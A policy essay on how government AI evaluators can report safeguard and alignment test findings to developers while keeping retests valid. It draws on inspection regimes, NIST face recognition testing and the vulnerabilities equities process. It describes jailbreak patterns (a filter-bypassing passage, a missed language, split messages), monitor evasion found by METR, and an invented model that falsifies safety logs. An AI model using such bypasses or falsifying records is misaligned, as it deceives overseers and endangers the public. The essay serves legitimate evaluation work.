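Ofsted usually gives a school about a day's notice. The best direct test found no sign that surprise matters, although Lazear's argument about speeding drivers suggests it should. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced visits. Inspectors made more than 16,000 usable measurements across 113 indicators.

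Unannounced visits found a failure rate 0.6 percentage points lower than announced visits did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surprise is unlikely to have raised the rate by more than about 1.3 points. One possible reason is that hospitals can't quickly change many of the things inspectors check, such as staff training or written procedures.

However, hospital staff can change their behaviour once inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers older patients at nearly 2,000 hospitals. Of those admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The difference was small, but larger at major teaching hospitals. Staff probably took more care while inspectors were watching, and the effect did not last.

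Surprise should matter most when the people being inspected can quickly hide or remove a problem. Staff at a drug factory can clean a room or destroy a record in an afternoon. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories, which often got weeks to prepare, while US factories mostly got no warning.

AI developers can also quickly change what an evaluator sees, for example by tightening a filter for a week. Before release, AISI and CAISI can't surprise a developer with the date of a test, because the developer has to give them the model. After release, they could repeat part of the test through ordinary customer accounts, so a developer that had loosened its filter after the official test would have no chance to tighten it again.

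### Deadlines, follow-up and legal powers

All of these inspectors put their findings in writing, so a later inspector can check whether the same fault has come back. They differ in how firmly they follow up. The FDA gives companies 15 business days to send a reply that can influence its next step, and the NRC checks that operators have recorded each deficiency. TSA had detailed findings but no timetable, and after about three years it had completed no repairs through its formal process. AI evaluators could set a deadline for replies without a new law, since the FDA's deadline is voluntary.

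These regimes also decide separately what to tell the inspected organisation and what to publish. A nuclear operator sees the whole attack plan, while the public learns only whether the plant had a finding above the lowest level. Ofsted publishes almost everything, which is reasonable because a description of weak mathematics teaching doesn't create a security risk. Details of a jailbreak could help an attacker, as could details of a gap in a nuclear plant's fence.

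The regulators of drugs, nuclear plants and schools rely on powers that AISI and CAISI lack. The FDA can enter a factory and refuse to approve a drug. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, and Ofsted has a legal right to enter schools. The US government did take Fable 5 offline, but it used export controls, which CAISI doesn't administer.

Legal powers don't guarantee repairs, even when an agency has full authority, as TSA had over its own checkpoints. But they do let a regulator publish unwelcome findings without losing access. A drug company can petition or sue over the publication of its rejection letter, but it still needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug in the United States. By contrast, a developer that objects to an AISI report can decline to offer its next model, so before testing begins, AISI has to agree with the developer on what it may publish.

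## Findings too secret or dangerous to pass on

An evaluator may have to withhold details from a developer even if it never plans to use the test again. Part of the test may come from secret intelligence, the finding may be dangerous, or an intelligence agency may want to exploit the weakness that the test found. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security, and it has published no rule since.

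### Secret knowledge of threats

AISI draws on secret information about threats when it plans its tests, so a test item can reveal what an agency knows. Suppose four of the invented test's 150 biology requests copy questions from a terrorist group's intercepted messages. If those requests leaked from the developer, the group could discover that someone was reading its messages.

That justifies withholding the four requests and the reason for choosing them, but rarely the weakness itself, because the evaluator can illustrate it with new requests that get past the filter in the same way. Reporting a weakness is harder when the topic is secret. If an agency has learned that a group is interested in one unusual chemical, even naming the chemical could reveal what the agency knows. The evaluator might then say only that the filter misses some ingredients of chemical weapons, and the developer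 would have to check hundreds of them.

### Dangerous findings

Suppose a model without safeguards describes ten ways to make a toxin, and the evaluator's chemists judge that one of them would work. The developer can get the same ten descriptions from its own model, but it doesn't have the chemists' judgement. That judgement is the most dangerous part of the report because a novice couldn't tell which method to follow without it. The evaluator can withhold that judgement and still report that the model gave a workable method, how often it did so, and how much skill a user would need. The developer can use those findings to decide whether to delay the release.

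Withholding the whole finding is much harder to justify, because usually only the developer can change the model. But the evaluator has reason to worry that a report could end up somewhere like a bug tracker that hundreds of employees can read. AISI limits this risk internally by dividing its staff into groups with named members, who see only what their work requires. It also uses code names for companies and individual tests. A developer could handle dangerous findings the same way.

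VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google recently told the NSA and CAISI in private that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption, which would endanger the whole internet. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

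In early December 2026 the NSA issued a public warning and guidance for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. A bank can move to those standards without seeing the mathematics, which would mainly help someone trying to break the old ones. But discussions of the weaknesses had stayed secret for months, so the bank had less reason to switch quickly during that time.

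### Flaws that intelligence agencies want to keep

An agency that knows of a software flaw can use it to spy on a foreign government or a criminal group, but only until the software's maker fixes it. Meanwhile, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it against the public. The US government decides between disclosing and keeping such flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The United States Government (2017) published the rules in a charter, which sets out these steps:

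1. The agency that found the flaw recommends disclosing or keeping it. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
2. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to seek a consensus.
4. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. It meets monthly, or sooner if the matter is urgent.
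5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and whether agencies could get the same information another way. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret. The board can also choose a middle option, such as advising some organisations on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

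Few figures are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that agencies had kept secret after reviews in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 the makers fixed, although the charter calls for the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up.

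Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the government's report doesn't say how many flaws it kept secret. Officials had earlier claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that held in 2023, the government kept at most four of the flaws it reviewed that year, but nobody outside government can check. That count would also leave out flaws that skip the review, such as those an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement.

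Britain has a similar process for GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, whose National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations defend themselves. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) said that they disclose many flaws but keep some secret for national security reasons. IPCO, the office that oversees the use of surveillance powers, says GCHQ must find a "clear and overriding" national security benefit before it keeps a flaw secret. According to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, three bodies consider these decisions, and each decision is reviewed within 12 months.

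### Whether the rules cover AI models

The US charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would fit this definition, as would an unknown flaw in a web browser that a model discovered during a hacking test. In the browser case, the evaluator would need to tell the browser's maker as well as the AI developer.

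Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The charter excludes "misuse of available device features that enables non-standard operation", and an agency could argue that this covers jailbreaks, because the attacker only types an unusual request. The agency could then keep the jailbreak secret without asking the board. The definition fits a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive even less well, since neither is a security flaw in the ordinary sense.

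Another exclusion lets agencies skip the process for flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly, so CAISI could probably report most weaknesses to a developer at once. A disputed flaw could otherwise spend 20 business days in the process, plus any wait for the board to meet, which would use up nearly all of the 30-day review of a covered model.

The UK equities process covers flaws that the intelligence agencies discover. AISI belongs to the government's science department, so it is unclear what would happen if AISI found a jailbreak and GCHQ asked it not to tell the developer. When outsiders report a flaw to the NCSC, it exempts the flaw from the equities process and promises to disclose it, Townsend reports. AISI and CAISI could make the same promise about any weakness they find in a model that a developer lets them test. Intelligence agencies would lose the use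 of a few flaws, but developers would have less reason to fear that the findings of a voluntary test could be used against their customers.

### The NSA as tester and possible user

The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, but the agency also spies on foreign communications and has its own uses for AI. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief, who expects AI to greatly speed up work that now takes days or weeks.

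The NSA would gain little by keeping a biology jailbreak secret. It could ask the developer for a model without safeguards, and another attacker might soon find a jailbreak that government testers found in hours. But a flaw that let the NSA take over an AI agent on a foreign official's computer could be very valuable. There is no public evidence that the agency has kept such a flaw secret, and in the encryption case it warned the public sooner than the companies expected.

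Even the possibility that the NSA would withhold a flaw makes a clean report from the agency less reassuring. Suppose the NSA finds a serious flaw in 30% of models and discloses 90% of those flaws to the developers. A developer that hears nothing then has about a 4% chance that the NSA is withholding a flaw in its model. If the agency disclosed only half, the chance would be about 18%. A worried developer might also refuse to share its filter's live scores, which have helped government testers find weaknesses.

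Keeping the NSA out of testing would exclude the only federal agency that, according to VandeHei, has the skills and staff to attack the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes Ian Levy of the NCSC making a related argument about Britain. If the NCSC left GCHQ, he argued, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the defenders would be less likely to see them or have a say in what happened to them.

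Levy's argument depends on the defenders having real influence. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objects in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the UK's decision-makers come almost entirely from the intelligence agencies. The US board is broader and includes the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, but having such a board on paper isn't enough. According to Zero Day, the US process began in 2010, and for its first three years only the NSA reviewed flaws, following its own internal version of the policy. Michael Daniel, a former White House adviser, confirmed this.

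### Washington's restrictions in 2026

CAISI could act as a civilian counterweight to the NSA, but it has become less open and less independent. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' abilities. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped.

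Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could now soften findings to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director.

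CAISI can still give developers detailed findings in private, but outsiders can no longer compare a developer's account of a test with the government's. They can't read the rules either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents about its testing framework to a nonprofit, despite an earlier agreement to settle the matter.

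The September request to withhold new models from AISI came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the official aim was to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

The US aim is reasonable if a model can find flaws in government computers that officials need time to fix. But the request delays a second set of findings for the developer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September, among those affected. If AISI tests a model only after release, attackers may already be able to use any jailbreak it finds. In the 17 days before it regained access, AISI could have finished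 its automated tests and probably started devising attacks by hand.

### Ways to share part of a finding

A developer can appoint a few employees with security clearances to read the full finding and tell colleagues what to change. Nuclear operators similarly let a few trusted staff see the plan for a mock attack. But an engineer rebuilding a filter may then get instructions without the evidence needed to tell whether a different repair would work better.

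Developers without cleared staff are at a larger disadvantage. A start-up may have nobody with a clearance, and a foreign company may have nobody who can get one. If two companies' models have the same weakness, one company may receive a full explanation while the other gets only a verdict and spends weeks guessing at the cause. Governments can sponsor more clearances, but new ones may come too late for a 30-day review. An evaluator can narrow the gap by first writing an unclassified report for every developer, then adding secret details only where they would change how the developer fixes the problem.

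**Joint sessions in a secure room.** The evaluator can replay an attack for the developer's engineers without letting them take a copy away. The engineers can ask why each step worked and see how the filter scored each message. They would still need clearances for classified material, but a confidentiality agreement might be enough for a dangerous finding that isn't classified. The main drawback is that repairs would be slower, because engineers normally try a repair, rerun the attack and adjust the repair many times a day, which they can't do if every attempt requires a visit. The developer could install a copy of its filter in the room, but it would then have to trust the government to protect that copy.

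The evaluator could demonstrate a jailbreak without passing on the dangerous content. In the invented test, it could attach the fixed passage to a request that breaks the developer's rules but that any textbook could answer. The engineers would see the passage get past the biology filter without reading anything dangerous. This is the easiest option and needs no clearances. However, a repair that works on the mild request might fail on a severe one, so the evaluator would have to retest with the original requests and report only whether they still get through.

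The Federation of American Scientists proposes government-funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres could also help a developer that has no staff with security clearance, by reading the secret finding and checking the developer's fix. The federation considers the extra time and expense manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts.

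The proposal does less to address the NSA's double role. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work, so an assessor might hesitate to report that the NSA had kept a flaw for its own use. Giving the Commerce Department a say in choosing the assessors would make them more independent of the NSA, though it could slow the appointments.

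## How to give detail and keep the test useful

Most findings are neither secret nor too dangerous to share. When sharing these, the evaluator mainly has to protect its next test. It can do so by deciding early which test items it will use to explain a weakness and which it will keep to retest the model. NIST has made decisions like this for years in its test of face recognition software.

### NIST's face recognition test

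Companies send NIST a finished program, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs the companies have never seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes a round in which the main set held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. If NIST catches a program trying to contact a server or read an outside file, it stops all of that company's tests and deletes its results. Few AI evaluators have this much protection, because they usually test a model on the developer's own computers.

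NIST gives developers no sample of the images in its face recognition test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) refers them to public collections of similar photographs. NIST publishes error rates for whole sets of photographs and for particular population groups and types of image. A developer can therefore see, for example, that its program does badly on webcam pictures and look for more of them elsewhere.

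NIST has also described errors in words. In the most accurate result of the 2019 report, a program missed 58 of 154,549 searches. NIST's staff looked at the photographs that still caused misses and found faces that had aged, faces that were bruised or bandaged, a second face printed on a T-shirt, and pictures filed under the wrong identity. With that description, a developer can work on ageing faces without seeing any of the photographs. NIST ran the 2018 tests in three phases and gave developers technical feedback between phases.

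NIST lets each developer submit one program every four calendar months, according to its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025). The first reason NIST gives is "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". The limit also saves computing time.

Nobody seems to have measured how much fitting still happens, and the counting bound from the invented test is too loose to rule it out. After ten total scores on 154,549 searches, the bound would still allow a gap of about two percentage points, while the best programs miss only about 0.1%.

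In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), who works for the face recognition company ROC, compared the ten best programs from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The newer programs made less than a third as many errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera, but did about as well as the older ones on mugshots. If fitting explained much of the progress, the mugshot scores should probably have kept improving too. This is weak evidence against fitting, because so few mugshot errors remained that there was little left to gain.

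Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports that NIST paused its face tests in summer 2025 to add new sets of images. Running the same programs on old and new images of similar difficulty would be a much better way to check whether the programs had been fitted to the old images.

Secrecy has kept developers from examining the errors their programs make. Klare complained that it was unclear what errors remained in the tests on which programs now score almost perfectly. If all the best programs give the same "wrong" answer, the photograph may be mislabelled, but nobody outside NIST can check. Klare asked NIST to analyse these errors and share the results with developers, which NIST could do without releasing the images.

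Keeping test images hidden also doesn't make a test realistic. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, contrast reported accuracy of up to 99.95% with police trials in London, where an independent review could confirm only eight of 42 matches. They attribute the gap partly to test photographs being clearer than street footage. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if its held-out requests are all neater than the ones real attackers send.

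NIST has begun testing AI models on hidden data, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### What each choice costs

An evaluator can disclose some test items and withhold the rest. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding a large proportion, because a developer can use released items to generate many similar ones and train on those. It does not specify the proportion.

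An evaluator who discloses 100 of a test's 500 requests loses little precision. For a model whose true rate of answering such requests is 5%, the margin of error on the remaining 400 is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for all 500. Disclosing half would raise it to 2.7. After the developer repairs the model, the evaluator can compare its results on the disclosed and hidden requests. Suppose the model answers none of the 100 disclosed requests but 24 of the 400 hidden ones. If the two sets were equally hard before the repair, chance would produce such a split less than one time in 200, so the developer has probably fitted the model to the disclosed requests. For a weakness like the biology jailbreak, the evaluator has to withhold whole variants of the attack instead of a random share of the requests.

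A description of the failure with a few examples gives engineers most of what they need. Staff can write new examples that exploit the same fault instead of sharing test items, much as the Canadian institute suggests giving synthetic examples to readers who can't see a dangerous data set. Someone has to check that each new example exploits that fault, which takes time.

NIST's four-month limit would be far too slow for AI companies that release several models a year. An evaluator could instead limit the number of graded attempts, for example to two retests for each planned release, and let both sides talk as often as they like in between. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week in 2025, but they were looking for flaws, which needs no such limit. A developer that fails both retests would have to delay its model or release it with a known failure, so the evaluator should expect pressure to grant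 a third. But the limit gives the developer a good reason to test its repair properly before a retest.

Once the evaluator has finished with a set of items, it can release them to the developer, who can check the marking and study every failure. Before retiring the set, the evaluator should run the old and new items on the same model so that it can compare this year's results with last year's. It can't take back a release, and if the same staff wrote both sets in the same style, the released set will also help the developer prepare for the new one. Items with dangerous content should go only to the developer, if at all.

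A retest needs new test items. It should preferably also use new attackers, because people who have found one jailbreak may keep trying similar ones. New attackers will need a few days to learn the system, and a small institute may not have anyone to spare.

The evaluator can require a written reply by a fixed date. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish which recommendations they accept, with a plan and timeline for carrying them out, and why they decline any others. A named senior employee responsible for safety would be accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body.

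The FDA's response period of 15 business days would use up most of a 30-day review, so an AI evaluator might allow five business days for a serious jailbreak. With that little time, engineers may send their first guess at the root cause, so the evaluator should accept a provisional answer and ask for a corrected one later.

### What recent proposals say about the developer's copy

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of its own staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did this first. One of its staff spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The proposal's section on disclosure covers only publication. It compares four options, from no public information to a detailed report, and recommends detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive details,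 but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the removals affect its conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues assume that relevant staff at the developer receive the full private findings. They note that these could go to the whole company or only to certain people, but don't examine the choice further. Giving full findings is easier to justify in their setting because many of the faults are in ordinary software. In METR's pilot, changing one setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from another program, so the monitor ignored it. An engineer can fix a fault like that without training the model, and the evaluator can check the fix directly.

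*Audit Cards* focuses on what readers need to interpret a result. Staufer and colleagues leave open how evaluators should share the cards and with whom, but their template includes one item that would be very useful to developers, a statement of what would make the result out of date, such as substantial further training or a change to other parts of the system. With that in writing, a developer couldn't reasonably rely on an old pass after replacing its filter.

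In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments until the end of March 2026 on draft guidance for making automated benchmark tests valid, transparent and reproducible. Reproducibility is hard to combine with secret test items, because outsiders need the items to repeat the test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators whose ten members include the UK and the US, built on that draft in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep questions, answers or both private. It mostly covers capability tests, and excludes tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, for which deciding what detail to give is hardest.

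The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for independent testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows principles that expand on AEF-1 and are meant to promote transparency and integrity. The forum has also set minimum conditions for evaluators working inside companies. Charnock and colleagues summarise these as conditions for independence, under which evaluators should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payments that depend on the outcome. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions whether it gave the developer only a verdict or every test item.

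The Canadian institute comes closest to addressing the choice. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and developers, who may need "detailed findings, including vulnerabilities". It would let evaluators send jailbreak methods to the developer securely, but it doesn't say how they should retest a model after its developer has received them. At a meeting that UK AISI describes, government evaluators listed what to share as an open question.

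### Judging one's own advice

An evaluator that tells a developer how to fix a fault will later have to judge whether its own advice worked. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and US law bars a firm from keeping the books of a listed company it audits.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented test recommends that the filter score whole conversations, and the developer makes that change. An attacker might still get through by spreading a task over separate conversations. If the evaluator found this attack, it would have to admit that its advice was incomplete in order to fail the model. But it would probably miss the attack, because its staff would test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the recommendation.

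The evaluator can avoid much of this by describing the fault and the result it wants, and leaving the method to the developer. For example, it can say that a harmful task should fail however the user divides it, which is a standard that any design can meet. If staff suggest remedies, they can offer several and record them in the report, so that anyone reviewing the retest knows about the advice. People who had no part in the advice should run the retest.

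Charnock and colleagues borrow further protections from auditing and other inspected industries, such as rotating evaluators among the companies they assess and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. They accept that rotation means losing some knowledge of each company's systems. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, their colleagues who don't work with the developer could review the findings.

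The objection is weaker for a government evaluator than for an accounting firm, which might earn more from advice than from the audit. Withholding an obvious fix could also leave users exposed for weeks. Having a separate team do the retest is therefore better than banning advice.

### When fresh items run short

New test items take a long time to write and check. If three specialists each write and check eight harmful requests a day, 500 new requests take about 21 working days, essentially all of a 30-day review, but the developer might need a retest after two weeks.

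AISI already designs its tests in advance, so it could build a bank of requests before the model arrives. A bank of 1,500 would cover the first test and two retests. The specialists would need about three months to write it, but they could use it for several developers if none of them had seen or logged the items.

Evaluators can also vary the disguises. Putting each of 50 new requests in ten disguises makes 500 items, and software can apply many of the disguises. But these items are closely related, so they provide less information than 500 separate requests. Language models can help write new requests, but specialists still need to check them, and requests from one model may share quirks that a filter can learn.

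The evaluator can also accept a smaller retest. With 200 requests and a limit of ten answers, a model with a true rate of 8% would pass about 7% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the full test. A good model with a true rate of 4% would fail 18% of the time instead of 11%. The network's guidance notes that outside evaluators often have few resources, but leaves open whether test versions that need fewer resources count as good practice. An evaluator that uses a smaller test should at least report these error rates with the result.

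If the evaluator can't prepare even 200 new test items, it should report that the developer has blocked the known attacks but that nobody has tested whether the fix also stops other attacks.

### The report on the 500 requests

In the invented test, the model answered 40 of 500 harmful requests, and staff traced the answers to three weaknesses. The report to the developer could open with the verdict, the scores by risk area, and the time and access the testers had. The evaluator won't use these 500 requests to decide the retest, so the scores give little away. It could then describe the biology jailbreak like this:

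> When we placed a fixed passage of text before each of 30 biology requests, the model answered 24 of them. The passage still worked after light rewording, so blocking its exact words will not be enough. We attach the passage and three conversations that use it with mild requests your rules forbid. We tested the release version with all filters on. Please reply within five working days with the root cause, or your best guess at it.

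The entry on the missed language would be shorter:

> The filter missed ten harmful requests in the language named in the attachment, and the model answered them. The filter stopped the same requests in English. We attach two conversations. Other languages may have the same gap, and we suggest testing them.

For the split messages, the most useful extra detail is the time of each message, because the developer can use it to look up the filter's scores:

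> The model answered six harmful requests that we had split across several messages. The filter seems to score each message separately. We attach two conversations with message timestamps. The safeguards should block a harmful task however the user splits it.

The evaluator would keep the rest of its material for the retest.

| Weakness | What the evaluator withholds | How the retest runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
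| Biology jailbreak | The original harmful requests and 12 reworded versions of the passage | 60 attempts with the reworded passages and new biology requests, then two days of attacks by staff who did not find the original |
| Missed language | Eight conversations and the names of five other languages | 30 new requests in the same language and 30 in the other five |
| Split messages | Four conversations and other ways to divide a task, such as between a message and an attached file | 40 new tasks divided in new ways, and 100 long harmless conversations to count wrong refusals |

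The evaluator would also send 500 new requests and apply the earlier limit of 25 answers. The result would determine whether the model meets the standard, while the targeted attempts would show how broadly each repair works. Without those attempts, the model could pass even though the jailbreak still worked.

If none of the 60 biology attempts succeeds, the true success rate of such attacks is probably below 5%, because a 5% rate would produce no successes only about one time in 20. This estimate assumes the attempts are independent. Attempts that share a passage aren't, so the evaluator should treat 5% as optimistic.

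The language results would show most clearly whether the developer had found the root cause. If the filter stops all 30 requests in the reported language but misses ten of the 30 in the other five languages, the developer has added coverage for the reported language without fixing the gap in the others. The evaluator would then report that pattern and have to decide again whether to name the languages.

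The evaluator can keep the roughly 460 requests that the model refused and run them on later models for a rough comparison over time. These requests are still mostly unspoiled because the developer has seen only the totals.

These steps might just fit into 30 days if running and checking the automated test takes ten days, the reply five, the repair seven and the retest eight. A developer that needs to redesign its filter will miss that schedule. The evaluator should then list the weakness as open and set a date for the retest. That date could fall after release if the developer restricts access until then.

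### Changing the report for a capability test

Suppose the evaluator asks the model 100 difficult questions about planning laboratory work and it answers 62 correctly. The government has set 70% as the score at which a developer should add stronger safeguards.

The developer can act on this without seeing the questions, but it needs to know the uncertainty. With only 100 questions, a score of 62% is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 71%. Evaluators should therefore report that the model is probably below the threshold, but that the test can't quite rule out that it has reached it. The developer may prefer to add the safeguards now, since its next version could well reach the threshold.

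The evaluator should be fairly open about how it ran the model, including the tools it provided and the number of attempts it allowed. The developer knows its model best and may notice that a poor setup held the score down. If the developer can show that the model does much better with another tool, the evaluator should rerun the test. But the developer has little reason to volunteer such evidence, so the evaluator should also try several setups itself.

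The evaluator could describe the failures broadly, for example by saying that the model plans well but often gets quantities wrong. It should withhold the questions, the grading rules and the successful answers, because the developer could use them to tune the model to the test. The network's guidance offers a middle option, keeping only the answers private, but this gives little protection here because a developer can hire biologists to answer the questions.

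Usually the developer has made no repair for the evaluator to retest. But if the developer says it has removed dangerous knowledge from the model, the evaluator should ask new questions in a different format, such as asking the model to find the mistakes in a plan. It should also train the model a little more to see whether the knowledge comes back easily.

### Changing the report for an alignment test

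In a third invented case, a model falsifies a safety log in 12 of 200 scenarios. Evaluators should report what the model did, how often, in what circumstances, and whether its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed it was being tested. If they report that the model falsified the log mostly when an honest entry would have ended its task, researchers have a possible cause to investigate.

The evaluator can give two full conversations to a named group of the developer's researchers if they agree to keep the conversations out of training. It should withhold the other scenarios and any details that distinguish them from ordinary work. Even the short description could lead the developer to train the model on honest record-keeping. That training might really improve the model, but it would make a later test on logs less informative.

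The retest should therefore use situations that don't involve logs. The evaluator could test whether the model hides a mistake from a customer or overstates experimental results, if the same motive could explain both. If falsified logs fall from 12 in 200 to one in 200 while the other kinds of dishonesty stay as common as before, the training has probably changed one habit but not the motive. To make this comparison, the evaluator needs to have measured the other kinds before the repair, without telling the developer which ones it chose.

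An evaluator working inside the company could also check that the two conversations weren't used in training. Charnock and colleagues propose that such evaluators examine samples of the training environments and run tests on versions of the model saved during training. They argue that samples expose far less commercially sensitive material than the whole collection would. A sample might miss two conversations among millions, so the evaluator should ask for a search of the full training data for their exact text. The developer could run this search on its own computers while the evaluator watches. An exact search won't find paraphrases, and the developer might have generated hundreds.

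The evaluator can be much more open about weaknesses in the systems that monitor the model. METR found a bug at Anthropic that left some agents' work unmonitored, and the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. If the model in the invented case falsified its log while a monitor was switched off by mistake, the evaluator should report every detail of that mistake but withhold the test scenario.
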